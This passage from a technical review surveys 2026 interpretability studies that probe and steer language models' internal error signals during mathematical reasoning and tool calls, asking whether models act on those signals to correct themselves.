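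Ablating the line break alone did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after ablating the answer's last token alone and 0.31 after ablating both. The line-break activations are therefore sufficient for much of the error detection but not necessary.

These interventions measured whether the model flagged errors, not whether it fixed them. The restored activations may have carried some information about the answer itself as well as a judgement of it.

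### Four attempts to turn a signal into a correction

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use an error signal to improve answers to mathematics problems. A probe applied at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. Results varied between models, and the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.737.

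After only the first step of a solution, a probe reached 0.787, while a classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.590. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" from the first step whether it will succeed. But a signal that comes before a mistake predicts the mistake, and it could come from the difficulty of the problem. Even among attempts at the same problem, though, wrong attempts had higher average error scores than right ones (for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.48 compared with 0.28).

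They then tried four ways of using the signal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction while the model writes | From 53 to between 47 and 56 | From 60 to between 60 and 64 |
| Pick the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62 (majority vote: 75) | 70 (majority vote: 75) |
| Ask the model to revise every answer | From 60 to 57 | From 70 to 67 |
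| Blend in activations from a correct solution, half and half | From 65 to 0 | From 33 to 7 |

Yuan and colleagues found that picking among solutions, asking for revisions and blending in another solution's activations did not turn the model's error signal into better answers. This is narrower than their conclusion that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The first two methods don't change the activations, so they can't test whether the signal is causal. Even when the model revised only answers known to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point, so better detection would hardly have helped. Blending activations made the output incoherent, which is little evidence about the error signal in particular.

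Subtracting the error direction is also an odd way to encourage correction. If the signal prompts the model to check its work, weakening it should make the model check less. Yet in a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though there were so few suitable problems that this may be only a couple of extra right answers.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether error signals affect behaviour, but they tested different things.

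| | Kumaran and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short factual answers | Mathematics with written reasoning |
| Signal | Whether the model will reject its answer | Whether the solution is wrong |
| Main change to activations | Restore what the researchers had removed | Weaken the signal, or mix in another solution |
| Measure of success | The model flags wrong answers | The model gives right answers |

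Both results can be true, because a model may use a signal to report an error without knowing how to fix it.

### Recoveries that the text doesn't announce

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, strengthened a signal instead of weakening it. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All four reason at length before giving a final answer. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of the reasoning, ending in an arithmetic error, and the tested model continued from there.

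In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening gave the sum of 3 and 4 as 6, and the model concluded in its reasoning that she makes $20. In its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right total, $18, without mentioning the mistake. On grade-school problems, the three R1-based models recovered this way in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6%.

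The four models did this much less often after their own errors. Phan and colleagues report rates of 0.2% to 1.9% on ordinary grade-school problems, but those are shares of all problems, including the many where the reasoning was right. Among problems where the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the rates work out to about 5% to 11%.

The models may have redone the arithmetic while writing the final answer. To test whether they ignored the faulty reasoning, the researchers hid the question. The largest model still recovered in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% when it could see the question, so it must have used the reasoning. But the reasoning contained the numbers to add, so the model could have added them again without noticing that the first sum was wrong.

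The steering experiment is more informative. It uses a "critique vector", which is the average activation from final answers that recovered from an inserted error minus the average from ordinary right answers. Adding this vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the grade-school problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models better at finding mistakes in other solutions.

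The critique vector can therefore influence recovery, but it may represent general doubt more than error detection. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait" and "Nope", and adding it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions. On ordinary problems from MATH500, where most answers were already right, adding it changed the four models' results by between -0.2 and +1.4 points.

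### Error signals in chains of steps and tool calls

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) simulated an agent that had made an early mistake. They used chains of two to four linked calculations, replaced an earlier answer in the chain with a wrong one, and let the model continue. They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

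Probes detected the corrupted histories with AUROCs above 0.98, and above 0.91 for kinds of error left out of their training. But they could not predict which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs at chance level (0.47 to 0.53).

A probe trained to detect corruption gives nearly every corrupted history a high score, whether or not the model goes on to recover. This is a good reason not to treat a strong error signal as a sign that an agent is about to fail or correct itself, though a probe trained directly on failures might find something this one missed.

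Goel and colleagues also had the model regenerate the earlier answer whenever the probe raised an alarm. The share of corrupted cases that raised an alarm then fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the chains even without an inserted error, and inserted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so removing all of them would have raised accuracy by only that much.

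Tool calls are closer to what agents do. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 tool-calling tasks each. They trained probes to detect errors from the last token of the call, using only models that made roughly 80% or more of their calls correctly. Most probes had AUROCs above 0.80, and AUROCs were about 0.06 higher for the largest models than for models with around 8 billion parameters. Many probes also detected kinds of error that weren't in their training data.

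Some of these errors were plausible but wrong values, such as a valid date that isn't the one the user wanted. A tool may accept such a value without an error message, so an internal signal could be an agent's best chance of noticing the mistake. But Yeats and colleagues ended each test after the call, so the results don't show whether an agent given another turn would act on the signal.

*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks a model's activations over several turns, including in airline and retail tasks. In failed attempts, the activations followed different paths from those in successful ones, often reversing direction or settling too early. The paper uses these differences to decide when to make the model reason further. An outside monitor therefore acts on the signal, and the agent itself may not.

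### Changing a decision before a tool call

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, changed a model's activations just before it chose whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. When a classifier that read the activations flagged a likely mistake, the researchers added a vector designed for that kind of mistake.

In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions. The intervention corrected 107 of them, changed 46 to a different wrong action and left 47 unchanged. The classifier also flagged 93 right decisions, and the intervention made 52 of them (56%) wrong, so the net gain was 55 right decisions.

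In the paper's example, the vector worked much like a scripted recovery, moving the model from searching for flights to asking the user for more information in all three cases. This was right when the user hadn't given a departure city. When the user wanted something the tools couldn't provide, it replaced one mistake with another, because the model should have declined. When the request was already complete, it replaced a correct search with an unnecessary question.

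The choice of vector still mattered in this model. A random vector of the same size gained 14 decisions, and vectors meant for other kinds of mistake lost 17. In Mistral-7B, the designed vector gained 12 decisions while random ones gained 29 on average, so the intervention had no specific benefit.

Li and Li also tested three newer models against criteria fixed in advance, and only Qwen3-8B met them. Of its 87 errors of the chosen kind, 38 became correct decisions and 14 became different errors. None of the six correct decisions that the classifier flagged became wrong, but with so few cases, the true rate at which this happens could be as high as 39%.

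They also found that the layers where a classifier best detected mistakes were not always those where steering worked best. Steering can change how often a model uses tools without making it better at its task. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering cut Mistral-7B's average number of tool calls on mathematics problems from 3.90 to 0.56. Steering towards more calls generally did not improve results and often made them worse.

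These interventions show that activations can control an agent's decisions. They don't show self-correction, because the researchers' classifier triggered each intervention and their vector produced the change.

### Scripts, signals and training

An internal error signal could trigger a scripted response just as easily as a diagnosis. Probes that work on unfamiliar kinds of error probably detect something that many errors share. An agent that relied on such a signal could detect that something was wrong but could not identify the error from the signal alone.

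Activation patching could help test whether an agent diagnoses its error or follows a script. In a test that none of these studies includes, researchers would copy activations from one failed state into another failed state of the same task that needs a different repair. If the agent then made the repair that suited the first state, its choice would depend on information about the particular error. If it made the same move in both states, with or without the patch, it would probably be following a script.

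Training could create a new error signal or teach a model to respond to one it already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second possibility in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They identified a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B shortly before a change of approach in a piece of reasoning. Adding this direction to a version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, while adding it to the original model did not. The direction therefore existed before the training, but only the trained model responded to it this way. However, the model was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers measured how often it wrote these words, not how often it corrected itself successfully.

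Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked an internal error signal across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during reinforcement learning on outcome rewards. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the AUROC of probes for one kind of inserted arithmetic error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so an earlier change would not show up. Accuracy also improved very little, and the model may have learned to make better use of an unchanged error signal.

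A stable probe can also mean that training barely changed the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left out several models trained by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to those of the models they started from.

No study reviewed here compares an error signal, or its effect on behaviour, before and after an agent is trained with reinforcement learning. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) comes closest. It probed a 3-billion-parameter model acting as a simple agent and found similar results before and after reinforcement learning. But the probe read the current state of the task, not errors, and the training did not raise the agent's reward.

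The two versions of Qwen3-4B that Zhu and colleagues compared would suit such a study because the trained one corrected more failed tool calls. Researchers could train a probe on each version, then ablate the error signal in both and count the corrections again. If the probes worked equally well but ablation reduced corrections much more in the trained version, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to act on a signal it already had. The ablation would need to cover every copy of the signal, since Gemma could still detect errors after losing one.
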